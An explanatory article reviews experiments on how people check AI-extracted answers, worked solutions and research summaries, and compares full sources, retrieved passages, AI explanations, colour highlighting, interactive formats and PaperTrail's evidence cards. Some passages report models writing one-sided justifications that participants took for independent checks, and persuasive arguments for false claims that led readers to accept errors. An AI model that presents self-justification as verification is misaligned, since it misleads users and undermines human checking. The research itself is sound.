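When an AI answer comes from an article rather than a table, a tool can show the reader the whole article, a few selected passages, or an AI's explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, gave each of these to a different group of people and had all the groups check answers about the same articles.

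### One task, three kinds of support

The task resembles a job that researchers and lawyers now often give to AI, which is to pull the same few facts out of many documents into a table. A person then has to check the table.

The researchers used three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, an AI model filled in five fields: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the same model write a plausible false version of each. For the article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the model changed the location from Scotland to Alberta, Canada. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were false.

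The 162 participants, all from the United States, were members of the public recruited online. Each judged 15 answers, and a button beside each answer opened one kind of support, depending on the group (54 people each):

- **Full article:** the original PDF, which participants could scroll and search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and its field name according to BM25, a search method that scores a text by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight.
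- **Explanation:** a language model's reasoning about the answer.

Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated how sure they were. At the end, they rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
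| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations by 45%. Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.08 for accuracy). But the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were true, so it must have accepted many false ones.

### How many false answers each group caught

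The paper's text does not give separate rejection rates for true and false answers, but they can be calculated from the group averages. Let s be the share of answers that are false (0.3), H the error detection rate and F the false rejection rate. Then

accuracy = (1 − s)(1 − F) + sH

acceptance = (1 − s)(1 − F) + s(1 − H).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes F, and adding them removes H:

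H = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance)/(2s)

F = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance − s)/(2(1 − s)).

For the full-article group, H is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6 = 0.74, and F is 1 − (0.857 + 0.715 − 0.3)/1.4 = 0.09. The next table gives the results for all three groups, along with d-prime (how well each group tells true from false) and the criterion (how readily it accepts).

| Calculated from group averages | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
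|---|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected (H) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| True answers rejected (F) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d-prime | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| True answers rejected per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

People with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article and three times as many as people with passages, but were just as confident. Their overall accuracy was hardly lower because most answers were true and they rejected almost none of those. The similar d-primes suggest that explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, true or false.

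The tests reported with the paper's chart of accuracy on false answers provide a check on this calculation. Irons and colleagues report that people with explanations scored 1.18 standard deviations below people with the full article and 1.78 below people with passages. (The sentence names the explanation group twice, evidently a misprint.) The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, which imply standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points. Those are plausible when each person sees only four or five false answers.

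The d-prime for the explanation group is the least certain figure, because it depends on a false rejection rate close to zero. It would be about 1.6 if 28% of that group's answers had been false instead of 30%, and about 2.3 if 32% had been false. In both cases, the detection rate would stay near 40% and the criterion above 1.

The seven-point advantage of passages over the full article in catching errors is small enough to be chance. Passages also led people to reject more true answers, possibly because of how the search worked. Its query included the AI's answer, so if the article expressed the same fact in other words, the search could return three paragraphs that did not contain it. A lack of support rightly counts against a false answer such as "Alberta, Canada", but it is misleading when the answer is true, and the reader had no way to look further.

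The best kind of support depends on how much harm each type of mistake does. Per 100 answers, people using passages missed 12 fewer errors than people using explanations, but they rejected 10 more true answers and took about 13 minutes longer. In a dataset for a medical review, a missed error could distort the conclusions, while a wrongly rejected answer only has to be looked up again. At the speeds in the first table, an hour of checking would catch about 17 errors with the full article, 26 with passages and 17 with explanations. These figures are rough because the researchers timed only correct judgments, most of which accepted true answers.

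### Short answers and summaries

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers (the location and the technology) with synthesised answers, which were lists or summaries (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). For simple answers, the kind of support did not significantly affect accuracy.

For synthesised answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. Acceptance also varied more, with people accepting the most synthesised answers when they had explanations and the fewest when they had passages. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because three paragraphs may not cover a list whose items come from all over an article.

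A synthesised answer also contains several claims, and participants had to accept or reject it as a whole. The false recommendations for the capercaillie were feeding stations across the Cairngorms estates, limits on hunting and a public education campaign. The first is close to the true answer, but the true answer mentions neither of the others. Someone who confirmed the first item and stopped there would have accepted all three. Separate buttons for each item might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test them.

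### Automating the search or the verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation. Machines that gather information usually help people perform better. Machines that also recommend a decision can make people complacent, so they follow the task less closely and notice fewer of the machine's errors. The retrieved passages automated only the search for evidence, while the AI explanations also gave a verdict.

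A series of Google DeepMind experiments that varied how much of a single AI's output people saw supports this account. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online raters judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers tested ten versions of the assistant's help on the sentences where the AI was least confident. On 280 such sentences, the AI alone was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

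Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident, and the verdicts of raters shown only this evidence when it was not, gave the best overall accuracy, at 91.3% compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

However, as raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. The CSIRO experiment could not have revealed such a change because each person judged only 15 answers.

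The explanations in the CSIRO experiment combined a verdict with reasons for it, so the results don't show which of the two made people complacent. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment that separated them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

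The AI's recommendation alone improved people's decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel. Adding the reasons made people follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. This suggests that persuasive reasons can do harm beyond any done by the recommendation itself. But whether a proposal deserves to pass is a matter of judgment, which people can't settle by checking a passage in it.

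### A justification presented as a check

In the CSIRO experiment, the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had actually instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so participants were reading one-sided arguments that they believed were independent reviews.

It was reasonable to give a second opinion some weight, so part of the overreliance came from the false description. The result is relevant to the many products that show explanations a model wrote to defend its own answer. It is weaker evidence about a checker that looks for errors without being told which verdict to reach. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim helped raters.

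Despite the instruction, the model explained why some of the false answers were wrong, and the researchers showed participants those explanations unchanged. The paper does not report how often this happened. If it happened for about 40% of the false answers, participants who agreed with every explanation would have produced the rates calculated above, catching 40% of the errors and rejecting almost no true answers. The d-prime of 1.83 would then measure the model's ability to tell true answers from false ones, not the participants' ability.

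Trust is also hard to interpret. The explanations raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more answers, concluded that the AI was accurate, and so trusted it more. Higher trust would then result from failing to notice errors, though it could also lead people to check less carefully later.

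### When the evidence is one click away

People in the passage and explanation groups could not open the article. Most real tools link to the source, which could help a reader who finds the three paragraphs inconclusive or the explanation doubtful.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations when participants could also read the evidence. The 208 online participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, the AI's level of certainty and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

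| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. If "do more research" is counted as a rejection, d-prime is about 1.0 for all three groups. Yet people with explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence. Some probably found one document sufficient, and others may have relied on the explanation. Either way, easy access to the evidence seems to have limited the harm.

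All but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, whereas most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source. Having the documents in the same window probably helped, and so did the task, which was to decide whether a verdict was ready to publish.

The CSIRO experiment can't show who would check without being prompted, because the researchers excluded data from people who checked too little. They dropped a participant's responses on an article if the person had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of its five answers, and they replaced people who lost two or more articles this way. The full-article group only had to open the PDF once per article, so people in that group could have guessed on some answers without looking and still counted, which may have lowered their detection rate. The paper does not report how many people the researchers replaced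 in each group.

### An earlier comparison with Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found that explanations save time but lead people to rely on them too much. They gave 80 online participants 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players, so they were hard to judge.

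The study divided participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, the third saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT wrote these explanations from the same ten paragraphs that other groups read, although Irons and colleagues describe them as based on the model's own knowledge.

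Participants judged claims correctly 59% of the time when they saw only the claims, 73% with passages and 74% with the single explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with the explanation. Accuracy with passages and with the explanation was similar overall, but differed greatly when the claims were split by whether the explanation reached the right verdict.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
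|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse than chance on claims where the explanation they read was wrong. Those who noticed the error mostly did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation said it was false that a man had died and been buried in a particular place, then gave facts that confirmed it.

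Retrieved passages did not help much on these claims either. People who read them were right 54% of the time, which is close to guessing, though nothing had pushed them towards the wrong verdict. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and both the readers and ChatGPT did worse when some of that evidence was missing.

Adding the explanation to the passages brought no significant gain over passages alone and took slightly longer (2.7 minutes). When the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell from 54% to 43%, although with 16 people per group that difference could be due to chance. Adding explanations to sources had a similar effect in the Theta experiment.

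ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time in this experiment, which used a model from 2023. If p is the share of explanations that are right, readers of explanations and readers of passages are equally accurate when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

This gives p ≈ 0.70. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, readers would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% accurate with passages. The best argument for explanations is that they would then save time and also raise average accuracy. But readers would still accept about two thirds of the wrong explanations, and probably more once they got used to a model that is rarely wrong.

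### Arguments for and against a claim

Showing readers explanations both for and against a claim is meant to keep them from trusting a wrong explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Both changes were significant. Overall, readers were no more accurate with the two-sided explanations than with retrieved passages.

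The drop occurred because a language model can argue well for a false statement. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument against it included his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third, and some participants believed it. Without the source, participants could only compare how convincing the two arguments sounded, and this was the approach they described most often.

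In about 27% of the reasons they gave, participants mentioned that both arguments had reached the same conclusion, which happened when the model failed to argue for the other side. This clue may become rarer as models get better at arguing for whichever side they are asked to.

A newer experiment gives more support to two-sided explanations, but less than its abstract suggests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Each group had 25 people, and each person got eight problems. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to judge the answers largely from what the AI wrote. The d-primes below are calculated from the acceptance rates.

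| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Explanations for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who read the model's full reasoning did this equally well, with the same overall accuracy (60.4%). The difference is that readers of the two-sided version accepted the fewest wrong answers. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d-prime has a margin of error of roughly 0.35, which is too large to rank the four kinds of explanation. All the d-prime values are also far below those in the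 CSIRO experiment, where people could compare most answers with the source.

Showing two candidate answers instead of two arguments about one answer has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on which GPT-5 mini had low confidence. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, so the improvement came mostly from people adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

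## Coloured facts and interactive steps in worked solutions

When an AI solves a word problem, the reader usually has no article or table to check the solution against. The reader can only check the first steps against the question, and each later step against the steps before it. *HoT*, short for Highlighted Chain of Thought (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), uses colour to link a solution to its question. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

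The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its solution and puts the matching tag around each phrase that uses one of those facts. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a price might appear in yellow in both the question and the solution.

The model learns the format from eight tagged examples in its prompt. The researchers tagged an initial set of 15 by hand, and GPT-4o used these to tag the rest. In the hand-made set, a phrase counted as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it.

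Tagging also raised the scores of five models from 2024 by an average of two to three percentage points on most kinds of task, and four of them gained 11 points on trick puzzles. But models still gained 1.2 points when the answer tags in their examples were on random phrases, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the colours are in the right places.

### Correct colours on a wrong solution

Suppose a model is asked, "A coat costs $80. The shop takes 25% off, then deducts a $10 voucher. How much does the customer pay?" It outputs, "The $10 voucher reduces the $80 price to $70. Taking 25% off leaves $52.50."

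All three coloured figures match the question and the arithmetic is correct, but the steps are in the wrong order, which the colouring doesn't mark. The discount comes first, so the customer pays $60 − $10 = $50.

A matching colour shows only that the model copied a fact from the question, much as string matching shows only that a quotation is in the source. The $70 doesn't appear in the question, so the reader has to work out whether that step makes sense.

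Participants in the user study accepted a real solution with the same weakness. A man had ¥90 towards a music festival costing ¥420, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The highlighted facts were all correct, and the model correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84. But it then subtracted only the ¥90, so it reported that he still needed ¥330 instead of ¥246.

The colours in the question can also mislead, because the model that answers the question chooses them. One passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter. The model left the third one unhighlighted and answered "two", so a reader who looked only at the coloured phrases would have accepted the wrong answer.

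### Faster verdicts and more missed errors

In the study, 63 undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten solutions to arithmetic or reading comprehension questions. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. One group saw the solutions with colours, and the other saw the same text without them. Participants had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper or outside help.

The last two rows of the table follow from the published rates.

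| | With colours | Without colours |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per solution | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Right solutions accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong solutions rejected (H) | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| d-prime | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Criterion | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Colours cut the time by about a quarter. People who saw them accepted more right solutions, but also 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% for people without colours. The higher criterion reflects this readiness to accept. Their d-prime was lower, so the colours did not make them better at telling right solutions from wrong ones and may have made them worse.

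The evidence for the extra missed errors is also stronger than the evidence for the benefit on right solutions. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests, but they give the spread of scores. If that spread is the standard deviation between participants and the groups were about equal in size, the gap on wrong solutions is 2.6 standard errors, while the gap on right ones is only 0.9 and could easily be chance.

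The researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect" when someone ran out of time, which complicates the comparison. People without colours were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their rejection rates for both right and wrong solutions. If they ran out of time in a tenth of their judgments, and would otherwise have accepted half of those solutions, their true rejection rates would be about 67% for wrong solutions and 16% for right ones. They would still have caught more errors than people with colours, while rejecting about as many right solutions.

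Nguyen and colleagues argue that colours should still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If m is the share of solutions that are right, the reader's accuracy in per cent is

with colours: 84.5m + 54.8(1 − m)

without colours: 78.8m + 72.2(1 − m).

Colours would make readers more accurate overall when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, readers would be 83% accurate with colours and 78% without, but a reader who accepted everything would be 95% accurate. For every 100 solutions from that model, colours would save readers about 25 minutes and prevent about five wrongful rejections, but readers would miss 2.3 of the five errors instead of 1.4.

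### Why a highlight can look like an endorsement

The researchers warn that highlighted evidence can make an answer look more trustworthy even when the reasoning is flawed. This could happen in at least two ways. Readers may take the colours as a sign that someone has already checked the solution, or they may check that every colour matches and stop before they reach the reasoning. The second explanation fits the shorter times, but the results don't establish which is correct.

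*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), an older experiment, found a different danger. Good highlights helped online workers classify texts faster, but bad ones could make them less accurate. When every highlight was bad, workers were still at least as fast as those without highlights, perhaps because they learned to ignore the highlights. Readers of the coat solution would have no such reason to ignore the colours, since each one correctly marks a copied fact.

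### Three ways to step through a solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive formats that let the reader move through the steps, all built from the same tagged solutions.

The interactive formats show the question and a summary of its facts on the left and the solution on the right. Each quantity keeps the same colour throughout. Buttons let the reader step forwards or backwards through the solution, as in a code debugger.

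The first format, interactive text, shows one written step at a time. For the coat, the reader would see the voucher step, then press a button to see the discount. The second turns the solution into simple code, such as "price = price − 10" followed by "price = price × 0.75", beside a panel that shows the current values. The third draws a graph, in which arrows would lead from boxes for the $80 and the $10 to $70, and from there to $52.50.

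The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates from two US universities and excluded four who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question. Each participant used one format to judge ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of error, such as a missing step, a wrong operation or an invented fact. Anyone who marked a solution as incorrect also had to name the faulty step.

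| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures, but did not differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result for all three measures, probably a copying mistake, so the pairwise comparisons are more reliable.

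The first column is hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would score 90%, better than any of the four groups. With these proportions,

accuracy = 0.9H + 0.1(1 − F).

F must lie between 0 and 1, so the error detection rate H was between 71% and 82% for ordinary text and between 84% and 95% for the graph. People with the graph therefore caught more errors. But each person saw only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether they also became more likely to reject correct ones.

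The second column helps here, because a reader who is only generally suspicious would not know which of the four to seven steps is wrong. The graph's 19-point advantage in identifying the faulty step suggests that people understood the solutions better. Zhou and colleagues could not show that the formats helped more with some kinds of error than others.

### Colour or controls

Colours do not always lead readers to miss more errors, since all three interactive formats had colours as well.

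Nguyen and colleagues changed only the colours, whereas Zhou and colleagues added colours, a summary, a second panel and buttons all at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these helped. People did about as well with the code format, which did not hide later steps, as with interactive text, so seeing one step at a time may not be essential. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click but do not report whether people who used the buttons more caught more errors.

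Unlike the coloured text, the graph and code formats display the operations. In the coat example, the graph's arrows would show the voucher being subtracted before the discount is applied. The reader would still have to notice that the question gives the opposite order.

The tasks also differed. In the interactive experiment, participants had to look for a faulty step and soon discovered that most solutions had one, so they had little reason to treat a colour as an endorsement. In the study of colours alone, half of the solutions were right, and participants only had to give a verdict before time ran out. To separate the effects of colours and controls, researchers would have to vary them independently, using the same solutions and a more realistic share of errors.

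### Results from 2026

Neither experiment appears to have an exact replication, but the closest follow-up found no benefit for error detection. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solutions into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a result. Clicking part of a step highlighted the earlier parts it depended on. In the final sample, 80 online participants each judged two right and two wrong solutions to grade-school problems, in either this format or ordinary text.

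People rated the new format as easier to use and more useful, but they correctly judged 62% of the solutions in that format, compared with 68% in ordinary text. This difference was not significant.

The results on errors look worse. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format caught at least one of their two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Even if all 13 had caught both, the group would have rejected only 35% of its wrong solutions (26 of 74). For ordinary text, the corresponding count and the 68% accuracy imply a rate between about 36% and 56%. The difference in how many people caught an error could still be due to chance (p = 0.06 in a simple test).

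Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, since the model's output was about three times as long in the new format. The two groups also read separately generated solutions, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the content the same.

More structure did not reliably help in static text either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats, some with an injected error. With ordinary step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With solutions that began with an explicit plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although more participants preferred this format than any other (26%).

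Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the percentages are consistent with counts as small as 21 of 22 and 2 of 26. The differences in false alarms could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap in finding the faulty step is larger, but the wording and the errors also varied between formats and could have contributed to it.

Interactive evidence gave more encouraging results on a different task, checking answers that AI agents had found on the web. In *HANSEL* (2026), people submitted the correct answer more often with the new interface both when the agent was right (96.4% compared with 89.3%) and when it was wrong (67.9% compared with 60.7%), though the overall difference was not significant. With coloured facts, by contrast, people did better when the AI's answer was right but worse when it was wrong.

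### Short problems and long reasoning

The two main experiments used students, who could often have solved the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that checking a solution is a different skill from producing one. People who can't solve a problem may depend more on the colours or the graph, which could make their checking better or worse.

The solutions came from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the share of errors was far higher than in normal use. Even Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, solved about 96% of the grade-school problems in Schröppel's tests. Readers who rarely see errors have less reason to open each step, and none of these experiments tested whether they would still do so.

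Current reasoning models can also write dozens or even hundreds of steps, including false starts and corrections. A graph of that reasoning would be much harder to read than one with five boxes. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reasoning this long, which draws the dependencies between steps and marks the ones a program flags as faulty. The program searches the web to check facts and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Sixteen people who tried the tool said in interviews that it was helpful, but the researchers did not run a controlled comparison of how many errors people caught with and without it.

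## Evidence cards for every claim in research writing

Researchers who use AI to compare or summarise papers have to check its claims against several long documents. They also need to find out what the AI left out, although nothing in its answer marks the omissions.

Even experts miss some errors unless they are prompted to look for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged AI answers about their own papers. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the AI had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, and only because the AI had got that scientist's name wrong. When the scientists used a checklist that included such details, at least five more found some.

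*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is an interface that points readers to the evidence for every claim. It splits both the papers and the AI's answer into single claims, matches them, and shows the results on cards beside the answer.

### Included, unsupported and omitted claims

The system works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and lists their claims. Each claim has to make one checkable statement that a reader can understand without the surrounding text. A program then attaches the sentences in the paper that are closest to it in meaning.
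2. When the user asks a question, a model answers it from the full papers. In a separate step, Gemini splits the answer into claims.
3. The system selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and Gemini decides which of them make the same assertion as a claim in the answer.

PaperTrail gives each relevant paper claim a card with its supporting text. The card is teal if the answer includes the claim and red if it omits it. When the user clicks a claim in the answer, the rest of the answer turns grey and a yellow bar marks the matching card. If a claim in the answer has no match in the papers, PaperTrail treats it as unsupported. A bar at the top shows how many of the relevant paper claims the answer covers.

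The prompt limited answers to 300 words, so an answer about several papers had to leave out many relevant claims. A red card therefore doesn't always mean the answer is flawed, and the reader still has to decide which omissions matter.

### What extraction errors do to the cards

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested claim extraction on text from two existing datasets, each with a reference list of claims. Precision is the share of extracted claims that matched the list, and recall is the share of listed claims that the program found. On SciClaimHunt, whose reference claims came from a language model, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.62. On BioClaimDetect, where people had marked the claims, precision was 0.63 and recall was 0.88.

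True precision is probably higher, because neither list is complete. The researchers inspected the unmatched claims for BioClaimDetect and found that most were valid. But the test did not cover the later stages, which could also go wrong by discarding a relevant claim or pairing two claims that differ.

In the clinic example, the program might fail to extract the 19-day average wait from the annual report. An answer that correctly gives this figure would then look unsupported, and no red card would appear for an answer that leaves it out.

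A spurious claim causes the opposite problem. Suppose the program misreads the report and extracts the claim that the new nurses shortened the wait. An answer that makes the same mistake gets a teal card, while an answer that avoids it gets a red one. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the supporting text on the card.

Suppose the papers contain 20 claims relevant to a question and the answer correctly includes ten of them. With a recall of 0.88 and no other mistakes, about one of the ten correct statements would look unsupported, and about one of the ten omissions would have no card. With a recall of 0.62, there would be about four of each. The coverage bar would show about 50% in both cases, so it would not reveal the missed claims.

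Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether an unsupported claim is a real error or just missing from the extracted claims. Every false alarm makes the reader search through the papers.

### Less trust, but no more editing

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers from NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source highlights. The first draft, about 300 words long, compared four papers on Mars exploration. The second defended one of those papers against possible criticism from reviewers. The order of the interfaces varied, and participants had about 20 minutes per draft.

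Both interfaces had a chat assistant that answered questions about the papers. With source highlights, clicking a sentence in an answer showed the original text in the panel beside it. PaperTrail was therefore compared with an interface that already linked sentences to their evidence, which is better than many everyday citations.

| | Source highlights | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
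| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.84 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail and found the interface harder to use. They did not edit the drafts detectably more, and their confidence and workload hardly changed.

It is hard to tell whether the lower trust was justified. The same model answered questions in both interfaces, so the answers should have been about equally good. PaperTrail may have revealed real weaknesses that the source highlights left hidden, but the red cards may have made reasonable omissions look like failures. The study did not measure whether participants became better at telling good answers from bad ones.

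The sample also leaves out some discouraged users. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study. Some had finished each task in under ten minutes without using the interface, some had typed gibberish, and others said that the slow system had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers chose whom to exclude without looking at the main results, so those results could not have influenced the choice. But the results describe people who were relatively willing to engage, and in everyday use some people would ignore the cards or give up on a slow system.

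### A reliance score that ignores meaning

The reliance score measures how much of the AI's draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word changes between the draft and the final text) / (number of words in the longer text).

A word change inserts, deletes or replaces one word, and the formula uses the fewest changes that would turn one text into the other. Before counting, a program removes common words such as "the", keeps negations such as "not", and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. A score of 1 means none of the counted words changed.

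The clinic answer shows why this score can't distinguish a corrected error from a rewording. In the original sentence, "Its average wait fell to 19 days because it hired two nurses", the error is the word "because". With a typical list of common words, the program would drop that word and keep only eight: average, wait, fall, 19, day, hire, two and nurse.

| Edited sentence | Effect of the edit | Words changed | Reliance |
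|---|---|---|---|
| Its typical wait dropped to 19 days because it recruited two nurses. | Rewords the sentence but keeps the error | 3 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Its average wait fell to 26 days because it hired two nurses. | Adds a second error | 1 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Its average wait fell to 19 days, and it hired two nurses. | Corrects the error | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

"Because" and "and" are both on the usual lists of common words, so the correction gets the highest reliance score, 1. A participant who checked nothing would also score 1, and so would one who checked every claim and found them all correct.

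Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the score to find out whether people physically edited the text. They acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the edited drafts, such as whether people had removed unsupported claims or added omitted information. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch more errors.

The study could also have missed a moderate change in the amount of editing, because scores varied widely between participants. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the 0.02 difference between the interfaces would have a margin of error of about 0.14, so PaperTrail might have lowered average reliance by 0.1 without the study detecting it.

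### Time pressure, clutter and a separate draft

More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure in their comments. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system made this worse because it took about 90 seconds to answer and annotate a new question, although it replied immediately to questions from a prepared list. One participant made no edits and spent the time asking questions to check the AI's answers.

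PaperTrail was also cluttered. It had three panels with scrolling sections, and one participant with a small laptop could read "only a line or two at a time". The lower usability score fits these complaints. Finer evidence saves effort when a reader wants to check one particular claim, but dozens of cards take time to read and sort. Participants clicked more with PaperTrail (12.5 times on average, compared with 8.3), but the difference was not significant, and the extra clicks could reflect either careful checking or confusion.

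The researchers also suggest that PaperTrail may have led some people to trust the AI more because they could verify its claims, and others to trust it less because they saw its errors. Reliance scores varied more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21), which is weak evidence for this explanation. A third possibility is that people trusted the AI less but left the draft alone because they relied on PaperTrail to warn them of problems.

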